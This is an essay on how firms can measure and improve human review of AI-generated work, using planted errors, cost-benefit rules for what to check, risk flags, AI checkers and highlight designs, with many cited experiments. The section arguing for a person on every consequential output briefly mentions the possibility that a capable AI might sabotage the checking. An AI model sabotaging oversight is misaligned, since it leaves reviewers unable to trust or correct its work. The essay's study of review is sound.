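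Recorded behaviour looks less reassuring than the Google and Ad Council figures. In Colombatto and colleagues' first experiment, 53% of the plans participants wrote after requesting advice were more than 80% similar to the AI's text. In Biro's simulation of patient messages, 19 of 20 physicians sent at least one faulty reply. These studies involved different people and tasks from the survey, so the contrast doesn't prove that its respondents exaggerated. Kelley and colleagues did not observe their respondents' behaviour.

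An accurate answer about when someone checks can still mislead. In the survey, 11% said they check when a result looks suspicious, absurd or at odds with what they know. Kelley and colleagues warn that such people may skip the check when the output contains only errors that are hard to spot. For example, an analyst who would look up an absurd revenue figure of €48 billion might not look up a wrong but plausible €480 million. Because the analyst does check suspicious figures, both the analyst and the firm can believe that errors get checked.

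### When confidence is still useful

Confidence is still somewhat informative. People in the Aalto experiments were slightly more confident when they were right. In the first experiment, their confidence averaged 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In Colombatto and colleagues' second experiment, people who were more confident in their own planning included more of the missing steps, with or without AI advice. Their confidence in the AI did not predict how many they included.

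Overestimation isn't universal either. In *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), an experiment with 704 people, participants' predictions of their scores on a six-question test were on average half a point to one point too low. A firm therefore can't correct for bias by subtracting a standard amount from what reviewers report. Participants' sensitivity was also better than in the Aalto study, with an AUC of 0.75 for people who had worked without AI and 0.70 for people who had simply used it. The difference between the experimental groups was not statistically significant.

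Reviewers' confidence could help a firm choose which decisions to recheck. By a rough calculation, if the firm rechecked the 20% of decisions that reviewers were least sure of, it would cover about 34% of the wrong decisions at the Aalto study's AUC of 0.62, and about 46% at an AUC of 0.70. Choosing at random would cover 20%. The calculation assumes that wrong decisions are rare and that confidence follows two overlapping bell curves, one for right decisions and one for wrong. The gain is worth asking reviewers one extra question, but in both cases most of the wrong decisions would not be rechecked.

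Feedback on planted errors ought to improve reviewers' self-assessment by showing them errors they would otherwise not know they had missed, but none of these experiments tested this. The closest evidence is discouraging. *Designing Against Deskilling* found that feedback meant to make people reflect on their own thinking did not significantly change bias or sensitivity. Feedback about a specific missed error is more concrete, however, and might work better.

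I expect feedback from planted errors to reduce reviewers' overconfidence more than it improves their ability to tell which of their approvals are wrong. A reviewer who believes they catch 90% of errors, then learns they caught 9 of 20 planted ones, has good reason to lower that estimate. With so few errors, the 95% margin of error is about 22 percentage points, but even the top of the range is only 67%. The reviewer still couldn't tell from this result which of today's approvals is wrong. A firm can test whether overconfidence falls by asking reviewers to predict their detection rate before each round of results, then checking whether the predictions get closer to the actual rates.

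### What to use instead of attestations and surveys

An attestation is still useful because it records who is responsible for a document. Satisfaction surveys can show that a form is confusing or that reviewers have too little time. But neither measures how many errors reviewers catch, so neither shows that a firm's review works. A firm can test this most directly by planting errors and measuring reviewers' detection and false alarm rates.

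A firm that can't plant errors can have a second person review a random sample of outputs without seeing the first reviewer's changes. Suppose the first reviewer finds 12 errors in the sample, the second finds 10, and 6 of those errors were found by both. The second reviewer found 6 of the first's 12, which suggests a detection rate of about 50%. The first found 6 of the second's 10, or 60%. If the reviewers work independently and all errors are equally easy to find, the sample contains about 12 × 10 / 6 = 20 errors, of which both reviewers missed 4. In practice both will tend to find the easy errors and miss the hard ones, so the true number of errors is probably higher and the detection rates lower.

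For individual documents, the firm can ask for evidence of the check instead of a statement that it took place. Next to the revenue figure, the analyst would enter the page of the annual report and the number printed there. A colleague can verify a sample of these entries in minutes, which isn't possible with a ticked box. The analyst also gets a second chance to notice an error, for example when copying out €408 million beside a draft that has €480 million. This method works only for statements that have a source, so it doesn't catch omissions.

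The firm should also log errors that clients or colleagues report after approval. The count will be too low, because many missed errors go unreported, but it will include kinds of error that nobody thought to plant. The review form can also replace "Have you checked this document?", to which almost everyone will answer yes, with "Which statement are you least sure of, and why?" The second question uses people's limited ability to tell which of their judgements they are less sure of.

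## Deciding which outputs need close review

Recording the page and the printed figure for every important claim takes minutes per document, so a firm with thousands of outputs a year can rarely do this for all of them. It has to decide which outputs get a close check, which get a quick read and which go out unread.

### What a check is worth

For each type of output, a firm can make four estimates:

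1. How likely is an error? Close checks of a random sample give a better answer than the errors reviewers happen to report.
2. How much harm would an escaped error do?
3. Can anyone reverse it? If so, the harm is the cost of putting it right, plus any damage done before someone notices. Correcting an internal note may take ten minutes, but a client can't easily withdraw a bid based on a wrong figure.
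4. How likely is a reviewer to catch it with the check the firm has in mind?

The expected benefit of checking one output is then:

error probability × harm × detection rate − cost of the reviewer's time

Suppose 2% of the consulting firm's company profiles contain a serious error, each missed error costs €5,000, and a reviewer's time costs €60 an hour. A ten-minute source check that catches 80% of errors prevents €80 of expected harm per profile and costs €10, a net benefit of €70. A one-minute read that catches 30% prevents €30 and costs €1, a net benefit of €29. If the profile is only for internal use and a mistake costs €40 to fix, the source check prevents 64 cents of expected harm and the read prevents 24 cents, so neither is worth the time.

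The estimate of harm can be rough. The source check is a better choice than the read whenever a missed error costs more than €900, so the firm doesn't need to know whether the true figure is €3,000 or €8,000. The cost of time should include following up false alarms, which can take longer than the check itself.

Some published rules leave out the detection rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on content moderation, weighs the harm of an undetected error against the cost of human review, but assumes that reviewers catch every wrong decision sent to them. If they catch only a third, this overstates the harm that review prevents by a factor of three.

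Including the detection rate in the formula creates a different risk. If a reviewer has a 5% chance of noticing that the draft misapplies an accounting rule, the formula gives the check a low value however serious the error is. The firm should then find a better check, such as review by a specialist, or stop using AI for that part of the work.

*Risk Is Not Review Value* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of choosing which AI answers to review. One ranks answers by their chance of being wrong. The other multiplies that chance by how easily someone could fix the error and how much it matters, then divides by the cost of review. The test used 720 answers about financial tables and scientific claims, half of them wrong, with room to review 144. Ranking by risk alone selected about 43 wrong answers that someone could correct from the available evidence, while the fuller ranking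 selected about 102. But the fuller ranking also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because many of them were hard to fix. No human reviewers took part, and the researchers set the rules for what counted as fixable.

### Accenture's four questions

A firm can make part of this decision before a project starts. Stackpole reports that anyone who begins an AI project at Accenture must answer four questions that help determine its risk level. A higher-risk rating automatically triggers extra processes and oversight. Accenture's published outline of the screening doesn't include the four questions or any figures on whether the extra steps reduced errors. A firm that wants its own screening could use the four estimates above.

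Rating projects takes little time because someone answers the questions once per project instead of for every output, but it misses differences in risk between outputs. The consulting firm might rate its profile tool as low-risk because most profiles are background reading, and then use it for a client who is about to make a bid. The project's rating should therefore set a minimum level of checking, which the firm raises for any output that goes outside the firm, affects a large sum or would be hard to retract. Firms can sort the actions of AI agents into tiers in a similar way.

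### Dividing 1,000 minutes among 1,000 outputs

Suppose a firm has 1,000 minutes of reviewers' time to check 1,000 outputs, 20 of which are wrong. As before, a one-minute read catches 30% of errors and a ten-minute source check catches 80%. The firm also has a tool that flags 50 of the outputs, 14 of which are wrong.

| Plan | Minutes | Errors caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read every output | 1,000 | 6 |
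| Closely check 100 outputs chosen at random | 1,000 | 1.6 |
| Closely check the 50 flagged outputs and read 500 of the others | 1,000 | About 12 |
| Closely check every output | 10,000 | 16 |

Closely checking random outputs catches the fewest errors for the time spent, because a close check takes ten times as long as a read but catches less than three times as many errors. Close checks are worth the extra time only where errors are unusually common. Here, 28% of the flagged outputs are wrong, compared with 0.6% of the rest.

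The plan therefore depends on how many errors the tool finds. Let *k* be the number of wrong outputs among the 50 flagged. The close checks catch 0.8*k* of them. The other 950 outputs contain 20 − *k* errors, and reading 500 of those outputs catches 0.3 × 500/950, or about 16%, of these errors. The plan catches as many errors as reading everything when:

0.8*k* + 0.158 × (20 − *k*) = 6

This gives a *k* of about 4.4, so the plan catches more errors than uniform reading only if the tool finds more than about 22% of them. A tool that flagged outputs at random would find 5%, and the plan would then catch fewer than four errors. If the close check caught only 50% of errors, the tool would have to find about 42% of them.

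The calculation treats all errors as equally harmful, so a tool that finds only trivial ones could exceed the 22% threshold and still make the firm worse off. The plan also leaves 450 outputs unread, with about three errors among them, so any output that could do severe harm should get a close check whether or not the tool flags it. Reviewers may catch fewer than 30% of the errors in the unflagged outputs, because errors are rarer there and people may relax when they see no flag. Even if reviewers caught none of the errors in the unflagged outputs, the plan would catch 11 errors.

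### Where risk signals come from

The simplest signal that an output needs close review is its category of task. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98% of one set of short factual questions, but only 19% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test. A firm can calculate similar rates from its own closely checked outputs. But knowing the category doesn't tell a reviewer which of 50 similar profiles is wrong.

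Source matching, which compares the claims in an output with the documents they should rest on, can help identify outputs that need close review. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent scientific papers and compared 12 AI systems that review papers. Their own system, Skepthical, had to retrieve and read the cited papers. In astrophysics it caught 47% of the planted citation errors, such as a reversed conclusion, and no other system caught more than 27%. In machine learning it had no advantage, apparently because the models' training had already covered the literature. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10% on unaltered papers. As with the astrophysics papers, a model's training is unlikely to have covered a client's annual report or a recent news article, so a firm should give the checking tool the sources.

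When there is no source to check an answer against, disagreement between models can help identify which answers need close review. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, used a second model to measure how improbable the wording of the first model's answer was. On a broad multiple-choice test, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty (guessing would give 0.5). On trivia questions, the first model's uncertainty did about as well in several pairings. All the models were small, and the method can't expose a mistake that both models would make.

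A model's confidence in its own answer is easy to obtain, but using it to choose which outputs to review misses many errors. In *Confidently Wrong* (Wang, 2026), three small models answered questions about company filings, then answered each question eight more times. When all eight repeats agreed with the original answer, that answer was still wrong 15 to 23% of the time, depending on the model.

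Wang also calculated what share of one model's errors a firm would cover by reviewing the 20% of answers that seemed riskiest. A random 20% would cover 20% of the errors. Asking the model whether its own answers were true would raise that to 37%, and using a classifier trained on the model's internal activity would raise it to 45%. Since 30% of the answers were wrong, even a perfect ranking could have covered only about two-thirds of the errors. A firm can use the classifier only if it runs the model itself, because the classifier needs access to the model's internals. The classifier also became less accurate when Wang applied it to a different set of financial questions.

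### What AI checkers miss

A firm can also ask an AI system to read the whole output and list its faults. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some by changing the text and others by deleting important passages. The best system, GPT-5.5, caught 71, the worst caught 30, and the systems together caught 93. Different models missed different errors, so using several helped much more than running the same model again.

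The seven errors that no system caught were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the details of the study's advance registration and a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. A careful reviewer would have asked whether any measures went unreported.

Litvak did not measure false positives. The best system made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, and the 11 systems in the main comparison made 3,641. Many of these must overlap, and some probably identify real faults in the original papers, but someone would have to sort through them, using time that could have gone to quick reads of other documents. Litvak ran the systems between March and June 2026, so newer models may catch more errors.

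A list of required contents can help an AI checker as well as a human reviewer. For example, a model can use the news articles to check that the profile names the largest customers and states whether any are leaving.

### A simulation of food-aid payments

Reviewers can use risk scores to choose which cases to open, and AI flags to see where in a case to look as well. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated both for SNAP, the US programme that helps low-income households buy food. From October 2027, states where payment errors amount to 6% or more of benefits must pay part of the cost of benefits. Many states therefore want experienced staff to check cases before paying, but they can't check every detail of every case.

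The simulation used federal audit records with known errors to compare three ways of choosing what to check: a statistical model that ranked cases by their risk of error, a hypothetical AI tool that flagged specific discrepancies, and the two combined. In the combined approach, reviewers checked the flags first, starting with the riskiest cases, and then searched unflagged cases. Of the 27 jurisdictions that started with error rates of 6% or more, the combined approach brought 26 below 6%, risk scores alone 25, and AI flags alone 19. Where the combined approach and risk scores alone both succeeded, risk scores alone typically took about seven times as much of reviewers' time.

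Much of that difference comes from the assumptions. Chohlas-Wood assumed that 80% of flags would point to real errors, and that a reviewer would spend five minutes on each flag and fix 80% of the real errors, or about 7.7 an hour. Without a flag, the assumption was that a reviewer would spend ten minutes on one part of a case, such as earned income, with a 50% chance of fixing any errors there. Even if every part contained an error, the reviewer would make only three successful checks an hour.

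The combined approach's advantage shrank under other assumptions but did not disappear. When Chohlas-Wood raised the success rate of unflagged checks to 80%, using risk scores alone cost 2.8 times as much as the combined approach. When the risk scores identified exactly which cases contained an error, using them alone still cost three times as much, because reviewers had to find the error within each case. These figures exclude the cost of building the AI tool, and the tool's accuracy on real case files is unknown.

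The imaginary tool had the same weakness as Litvak's real ones. It could compare a wage entry with a payslip, but it couldn't detect income an applicant had never reported. In Massachusetts, correcting every error the AI could flag was not enough to reach the target. The combined approach partly made up for this by having people search the unflagged cases, but nobody searched the flagged cases for further errors. In an alternative version where reviewers searched those too, all 27 jurisdictions got below 6%, usually at a higher cost.

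### The case for replacing reviewers with AI checkers

An AI checker costs far less than a person and does not get tired. GPT-5.5 reviewed each of Litvak's papers for about 30 cents. If the AI is also more accurate than the human reviewer, letting the human make the final decision could make results worse.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled the results of 106 experiments that measured how well people and AI performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the combinations, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, much as a reviewer does. On average, the combinations did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

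Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended on which was better at the task alone. Where people were better, the combination did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone, but where the AI was better, it did 0.54 worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at classifying birds. On the hotel reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI's help, still below the AI's own accuracy. On the birds, people were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI.

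Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI, but Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, found the same pattern in 420 papers on generative AI. People working with AI again did better than people alone, but 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone. Only 171 of the 1,955 results included the AI working alone, so the 0.35 figure rests on a small part of the evidence. AI agents also searched for the papers and extracted the data, with only small checks by the researchers.

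These averages are a strong argument against having a weaker reviewer routinely second-guess a stronger AI. They are less informative about a system where the AI handles most cases and people handle selected ones. In the 2026 analysis, human-AI combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, although the experiments also differed in other ways.

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) tested dividing fact-checking between people and an AI, using 1,918 AI-written sentences. The AI alone judged 87.7% correctly, and a majority vote of several people judged 80.6% correctly. When people decided only the 280 sentences on which the AI was least confident, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. It reached 91.3% when those people could also see the evidence the AI had found. This method made nearly 30% fewer errors than the AI alone, although several people had to judge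 each sentence.

Xu and colleagues found a much smaller gain when they tried the same approach on a wider range of tasks. It raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The AI was wrong and people were right on 8.9% of the items, so having people decide exactly those items could have added almost nine points. But the AI was often as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones, so its confidence was a poor guide to which items people should decide. The participants were members of the public, and specialists might have been right more often where the AI was wrong.

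People can also improve results when they are much less accurate than the AI. In the question-answering experiment in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), people alone got little more than a third of the answers right, and the best AI on each team got about three-quarters. The teams got 81.7%, mostly because people recognised a good AI answer and switched to it. Choosing between answers from two AI systems is easier than finding the fault in one draft, so a firm might show reviewers drafts from two systems when the drafts disagree.

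The most practical argument for AI checkers is that they can release some outputs without human review, once people have tested how often the outputs they pass are wrong. *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (Cho and Sun, 2026) applies this approach to questions about financial reports. One AI system answered and another scored the answer, sending it back for revision if the score was too low. Experts then judged a sample of the answers that passed, and the researchers used those judgements to set the passing score and the number of attempts.

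As expert judgements accumulated, the share of questions that the system could answer without review rose from 2.5% to 24%. About 1.2% of the released answers were wrong, below the limit of 5%. When the system released answers that the AI checker consistently scored highly, without testing those scores against expert judgements, it either broke that limit or released at most 1.3% of the answers.

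The calculation for such a test is simple when the firm chooses a single rule in advance. If 5% of released answers were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in a random sample of 59 would be 0.95<sup>59</sup>, or just under 5%. A clean sample of 59 is therefore reasonable evidence that the error rate is below 5%. For a limit of 1%, the firm needs a clean sample of 299. Cho and Sun need stronger evidence because they compare many possible rules at once.

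The guarantee holds only if the experts judge the sample correctly. If they miss half the errors, a rule that appears to release 2.5% wrong answers actually releases 5%. They therefore need to check each sampled answer against its sources, preferably with two people per answer, rather than read it quickly. The firm must also repeat the test when it changes the model or the kind of work, because the guarantee applies only to the system and tasks that were tested.

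### The case for a person on every consequential output

Others argue that a person should check everything that could do serious harm. A client or a court cannot hold an AI checker accountable, and the checker may miss the same kinds of errors as the system that wrote the draft. Jain and colleagues add that people may be harder to fool than AI, that human values change, and that a sufficiently capable AI might sabotage the checking. For these reasons, they expect people to remain necessary even if AI becomes more accurate overall.

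The expected-benefit formula often supports this view. Even if only 0.2% of outputs are wrong, the €10 source check is worthwhile when a missed error would cost more than €6,250. A wrong drug dose or a false statement to a court can easily do more harm than that, and the harm is sometimes irreversible.

Requiring a person to approve each consequential output works only if that person has time to check it properly. A firm with 1,000 minutes of review time can check the sources of 100 outputs, at ten minutes each. If it classes 1,000 outputs as consequential, each gets a one-minute read, and reviewers miss 70% of the errors in outputs they sign off on. The firm should keep the category small enough for the time it has, or pay for more time.

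For everything else, the firm can rely on AI checkers and flags, as long as it keeps measuring what they miss. Planting errors in copies of old outputs and running the tool on those copies is a much faster way to measure this than closely checking unflagged outputs. No reviewer has to read the copies, so the firm can plant hundreds of errors, including plenty of omissions. In the 1,000-output example, closely checking 100 unflagged outputs would take nearly 17 hours and find, on average, half an error.

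## Marking the passages most likely to be wrong

Once a tool has found the suspect passages in a draft, the reviewer has to notice and act on them. The usual method is to put flags in the draft, for example by colouring a doubtful sentence or listing missing points underneath. In most experiments, flags helped people catch more errors. In some, they also slowed people down, made them reject more correct advice, or drew their attention away from unflagged text.

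### The MIT and Accenture experiment

The task in the best-known test was almost the same as the one the consulting firm's analyst had. Gosline, Zhang and colleagues gave business researchers at Accenture text from ChatGPT and asked them to write executive summaries of two company profiles. *Enhancing AI accuracy by nudging users to catch generative AI errors* (Chakraborty, 2024) reports that there were 140 participants. They had 70 hours and could consult any source and use as much or as little of ChatGPT's text as they liked.

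MIT Sloan Management Review's *Nudge Users to Catch Generative AI Errors* describes the three versions of the text, which the researchers assigned at random:

- The control version had no highlights.
- The error-only version had orange highlights on statements that might be untrue. Below the text, a blue list gave points from the prompt that ChatGPT had left out.
- The full version added purple highlights to text that matched the prompt, internal databases and public sources, and so was probably correct.

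| | Control | Error-only | Full |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Omissions detected | 17% | 54% | 48% |
| Extra time, first summary | – | Not significant | 43% |
| Extra time, second summary | – | Not significant | 61% |

The control group also missed more errors than the groups with highlights, by 31% in the first summary and 10% in the second. These appear to be relative figures, and the article doesn't give the underlying rates. The 31% could mean that the control group missed about 52% of the errors when the groups with highlights missed 40%, or about 13% when they missed 10%. The article also doesn't explain why the benefit was smaller in the second summary. People may have got used to the highlights, or the second text may have contained different kinds of error.

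The purple highlights don't seem worth using, because the full version took much longer and didn't help people find more omissions. The blue list was more useful, but people still missed about half of the omissions, perhaps because they judged some of the listed points unimportant. The list also covered only what the prompt had mentioned, so it would have included the departing customer only if the analyst had asked ChatGPT about major customers.

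All three groups' final summaries were 60 to 80% identical to ChatGPT's text, as measured by similarity software. This is probably the source of the figure in Gosline's interview. The highlights helped people correct the draft, but apparently did little to reduce their reliance on its wording.

Afterwards, the groups gave almost the same answers when asked whether they were more aware of the types of error to look for. Chakraborty and Gosline interpret this as overconfidence, but the evidence for that is weak because nobody compared how many errors participants thought they had caught with how many they actually caught. The answers suggest that people can benefit from highlights without feeling that they have learned anything.

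The result has several limits. Accenture developed the tool, and its staff helped write the article. Participants knew the tool was hypothetical. People had also helped place the highlights, so the experiment shows what good highlights can do, but a fully automatic tool might place worse ones.

The lack of a significant slowdown in the error-only group is also fairly weak evidence that the group didn't slow down. If the three groups were equal in size and people's times typically differed from the average by 50%, the experiment had only about an even chance of detecting a 20% slowdown.

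The researchers also planted some errors without highlighting them, which could have shown whether highlights make people neglect the rest of the text. The article doesn't report how many of those errors each group caught.

### A traffic light for physicians

Qazi and colleagues, whose earlier trial measured how much wrong ChatGPT suggestions mislead trained physicians, have since tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, posted in June 2026, 72 physicians trained in AI assessed six written cases and could open a ChatGPT-5.1 recommendation for each. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations.

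The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw two cues. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, which was the same for every case. The other was a numerical rating of each case's recommendation, with a red, orange or green light.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself rated each recommendation, and their average confidence set the colour of the light. According to the trial's registration, the light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but short of 100%, and green only at 100%. The researchers had planted the errors, so GPT-5.1 was not judging its own mistakes. In ordinary use it would be, and it might well approve them, so the lights could be less accurate than in the trial.

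The treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). In the earlier trial, wrong suggestions in half the cases had lowered scores by about 14 points. The cues may therefore recover about half of such a loss, but the interval runs from a tenth of it to nearly all of it. The comparison is rough because the trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

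Everyone in the treatment group saw both the accuracy figure and the light, so the trial can't show whether the gain came from one cue or from the two together. A firm would want to know, since the figure costs almost nothing to display but the light requires three models to rate every output. The cues should also work differently, because the light changes from case to case and can show a physician where suspicion is justified, while the figure never changes and can make the physician more suspicious in general.

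Four groups of 18 would have helped to separate the effects of the two cues, with one group seeing both, one seeing only the light, one seeing only the accuracy figure, and one seeing neither. The researchers could then have compared the 36 physicians who saw the light with the 36 who didn't, and done the same for the accuracy figure. Each comparison would have been about as precise as the one they made, although testing whether one cue strengthens the other would take many more physicians. Adding a group that saw randomly coloured lights would show whether the light's information matters or any interruption makes physicians think again.

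### Highlighting the model's uncertainty

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Some tools highlight the tokens with low probabilities. This method needs no source documents, but it works only if improbable tokens are more likely to be wrong.

Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues tested the method with 120 people in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (2025). Participants used an AI search tool to decide which of two cars had more cargo space for its length. One group saw red text for figures that the model had given a probability of 50% or less. A second group also saw the more probable figures in green, and a control group saw plain text. In the last of three tasks, the tool's first answer often contained a wrong figure that the model had given a low probability.

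In that task, 26% of the control group chose the right car, compared with 53% of people who saw only red highlights and 58% of those who saw both colours. The gain came largely from people querying the tool again. Among people whose first query asked for the whole comparison, 15 of the 31 who saw highlights made a meaningful follow-up query, compared with 2 of the 19 who saw none.

The highlights were especially useful in this setting because the researchers had given the model the correct figures for every query in that task except the first, so anyone who asked again was likely to get the right answer. At work, a reviewer who follows up on a highlighted passage may find no source that settles the matter.

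The green highlights had a drawback, like Accenture's purple ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (2023), reports that people who saw both colours were slower than the control group on the first two tasks, where the tool was mostly right. People who saw only red were not measurably slower. In pilot tests, schemes with more than two colours worked less well than those with one or two.

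*Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), a study with 30 programmers, found that highlighting improbable tokens in computer code brought no benefit over showing the code without highlights. One likely reason for the difference is that an improbable number usually means the model also assigned substantial probability to other numbers, which is a good reason to check it. An improbable word or variable name may only mean that there were several good ways to write the same thing.

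Flags based on a source document avoid that problem. *GenAudit* (2024) describes a tool that compares a summary with its source article and marks the errors. People who checked summaries under time pressure found 62.2% of the planted errors without the tool's marks and 79.4% with them. Every summary contained errors, so the participants had more reason to keep looking than most reviewers do.

### Overreliance and underreliance

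These results show how many more errors people caught, but most don't show how much correct output people rejected. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, measured both with 400 participants. Each person answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. They did the same for two pictures of jars, estimating the number of beans or sweets in each.

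One group of participants saw plain advice, a second saw advice with improbable words highlighted, a third saw advice with a disclaimer that began "Remember to verify this information", and a fourth saw advice with the final answer left out. The table shows results for the logic questions, counting only cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. The d′ values, which I calculated from the published rates, measure how well people told right advice from wrong.

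| | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected right advice | d′ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain advice | 56% | 34% | 0.3 |
| Uncertainty highlights | 38% | 48% | 0.4 |
| Disclaimer | 44% | 29% | 0.7 |

The highlights reduced overreliance by 18 points, but underreliance rose by 14. The rise was not statistically significant on its own, but d′ barely changed, which suggests that people mostly became more reluctant to accept any advice. In the jar task, the highlights also reduced how often people fully adopted advice that was better than their own estimate, from 47% of cases to 30%.

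That trade-off might be acceptable when half the advice is wrong, as it was for the logic questions, but it looks much worse when errors are rare. If 2% of a firm's 10,000 outputs were wrong and its reviewers responded in the same way, they would accept 36 fewer wrong outputs but reject about 1,370 more correct ones, or about 38 for each extra error caught.

Participants also rated advice with highlights as less accurate and less helpful than plain advice, and spent longer on it. With highlights, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one, so the highlights did not help them learn when to doubt themselves. The Accenture highlights had no significant effect on people's trust in AI tools, perhaps because those highlights were based on more than the model's own probabilities.

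### Disclaimers

On the logic questions, people who saw the disclaimer appeared to become better at distinguishing right advice from wrong. This is surprising because a warning that is the same on every answer should only make people more cautious overall. Those who saw it may have reread the question and found the answer themselves, which would be a real benefit of friction.

But the improvement could be luck. Bo and colleagues compared each of three interventions with plain advice four times, once on the logic questions and once under each of three definitions of reliance in the jar task. Of these 12 comparisons of appropriate reliance, only the disclaimer's on the logic questions showed a significant improvement, and one such result by chance would not be very surprising. The experiment also lasted only about ten minutes, and Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a disclaimer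 that never changes.

In Colombatto and colleagues' planning experiments, most people missed the removed steps despite a standing warning to check important information. Most reviewers have probably seen such notices hundreds of times. A disclaimer takes little effort to keep, but a firm shouldn't count it as a safeguard until its own test shows that the disclaimer helps reviewers catch errors.

### Errors without a flag

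Every flagging tool misses some errors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), a detector that prompted a language model marked at least part of 74.9% of the 10,066 passages that people had labelled as errors. GPT-5.4 classified most of the misses as labelling mistakes, which leaves about 900 real errors unmarked.

Reviewers may take the absence of a flag as a sign that the text is correct. Misinformation researchers call this the implied truth effect, in which people more readily believe content without a warning when other content has one. *Iffy-Or-Not* (2025) reports that one user of a tool that highlights faulty arguments in web texts raised the same concern.

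The most detailed evidence comes from translation. In *QE4PE*, Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025) had 24 professional translators correct machine translations from English into Italian or Dutch. Some worked without highlights. The others saw highlights based on the translation model's uncertainty, on a separate error-detection model, or on edits made by at least two of three other translators.

To see how highlights affected editing, the researchers applied each set of highlights to the work of translators who had edited without highlights. The table shows the shares of text that translators changed, calculated from the published ratios. Each range covers the three kinds of highlight.

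| | Text under highlights | Rest of the text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dutch, highlights hidden | 22–28% | 11–12% |
| Dutch, highlights visible | 20–26% | 6–8% |
| Italian, highlights hidden | 11–18% | 3–4% |
| Italian, highlights visible | 25–37% | 8–14% |

The Dutch translators who saw highlights changed the highlighted text about as often as colleagues who couldn't see them, but changed the rest of the text a third to almost a half less often. This is consistent with neglect of unflagged text. The Italian translators edited both highlighted and unhighlighted text more when they saw highlights, so the highlights seem to have worked as a general warning for them.

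Neither pattern is conclusive, because only three translators per language worked with each kind of highlight. Fewer edits could also mean fewer unnecessary changes. The researchers planted 13 serious errors, such as reversed numbers and missing negations, and translators with highlights corrected 16 to 20% more of them than translators without. But most of the planted errors were highlighted, so this gain doesn't show how often translators corrected the unhighlighted ones.

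Most of the translators said the highlights had not helped them find errors they would otherwise have missed. As in the Accenture experiment, people's impressions were a poor guide to the effect. Some translators said they had stopped relying on the highlights after noticing unhighlighted errors, and had gone back to checking every sentence. Reviewers may therefore neglect unflagged text less when a tool visibly misses errors than when it seems to catch them all.

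Flags can be worthwhile even if reviewers neglect the rest of the text. Suppose reviewers catch 40% of errors without flags. With flags, they catch 80% of flagged errors but only 10% of the others. If the tool flags a share *f* of all errors, the overall detection rate is:

0.8*f* + 0.1 × (1 − *f*)

This exceeds 40% once the tool flags more than about 43% of errors. If the tool flags 60% of errors, it is 52%. If the tool flags 30%, it is 31%, which is worse than having no tool. All errors are counted as equally harmful here, as in the earlier calculation for 1,000 outputs.

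### Choosing what to flag

The experiments support flagging likely errors and omissions, and leaving text that is probably correct uncoloured. The analyst's tool could flag figures, names, dates and citations that conflict with the sources or don't appear in them. It could also list any missing required contents below the draft. Checking the draft against the firm's own list of required contents would cover more than comparing it with the analyst's prompt.

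The right number of flags depends on the harm an error could do. Suppose checking a flagged claim costs €1 of a reviewer's time, and the flag raises the chance of catching an error in it by 40 percentage points. If a missed error costs €5,000, as in a client profile, checking is worth the time when more than one in 2,000 flagged claims is wrong, but if it costs €40, as in an internal note, more than one in 16 must be wrong.

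By that reckoning the firm could flag almost every claim in a client profile, but then the flags would no longer direct attention. Translators in the QE4PE study, whose tools highlighted 12 to 20% of the text, complained that the highlights were distracting and often wrong. The programmers in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* preferred highlights that were specific and not overwhelming. A firm could start with a few flags per page, giving priority to the claims that would do the most harm if wrong. It could also record how often reviewers find that a flagged claim was correct, because if that is nearly always the case, they will probably stop checking the flags.

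The wording of the flag also matters. An analyst can check "Draft: €480 million. Annual report, page 42: €408 million" in a few seconds, whereas "Possibly inaccurate" leaves them all the work. Evidence of this kind reduced overreliance in the maze experiments, where people could see a suggested route run through a wall. If the tool has found no source, the flag should read "No source found" rather than imply that the claim is false.

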